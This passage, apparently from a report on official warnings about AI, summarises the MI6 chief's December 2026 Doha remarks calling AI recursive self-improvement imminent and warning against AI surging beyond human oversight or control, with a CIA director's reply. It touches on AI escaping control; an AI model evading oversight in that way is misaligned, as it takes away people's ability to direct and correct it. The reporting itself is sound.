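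### The head of MI6 in Doha

Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, was more specific about timing when she spoke in Doha on 5 December 2026. ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reported that she called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "imminent" and said that AI must not "surge beyond our ability to oversee or control" it. She also asked developers to open their laboratories to testing and keep people involved in key decisions, whereas McCallum had made no requests of AI companies in 2025. Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* reported that John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, responded by stressing AI's benefits but agreed that people needed to direct it properly.
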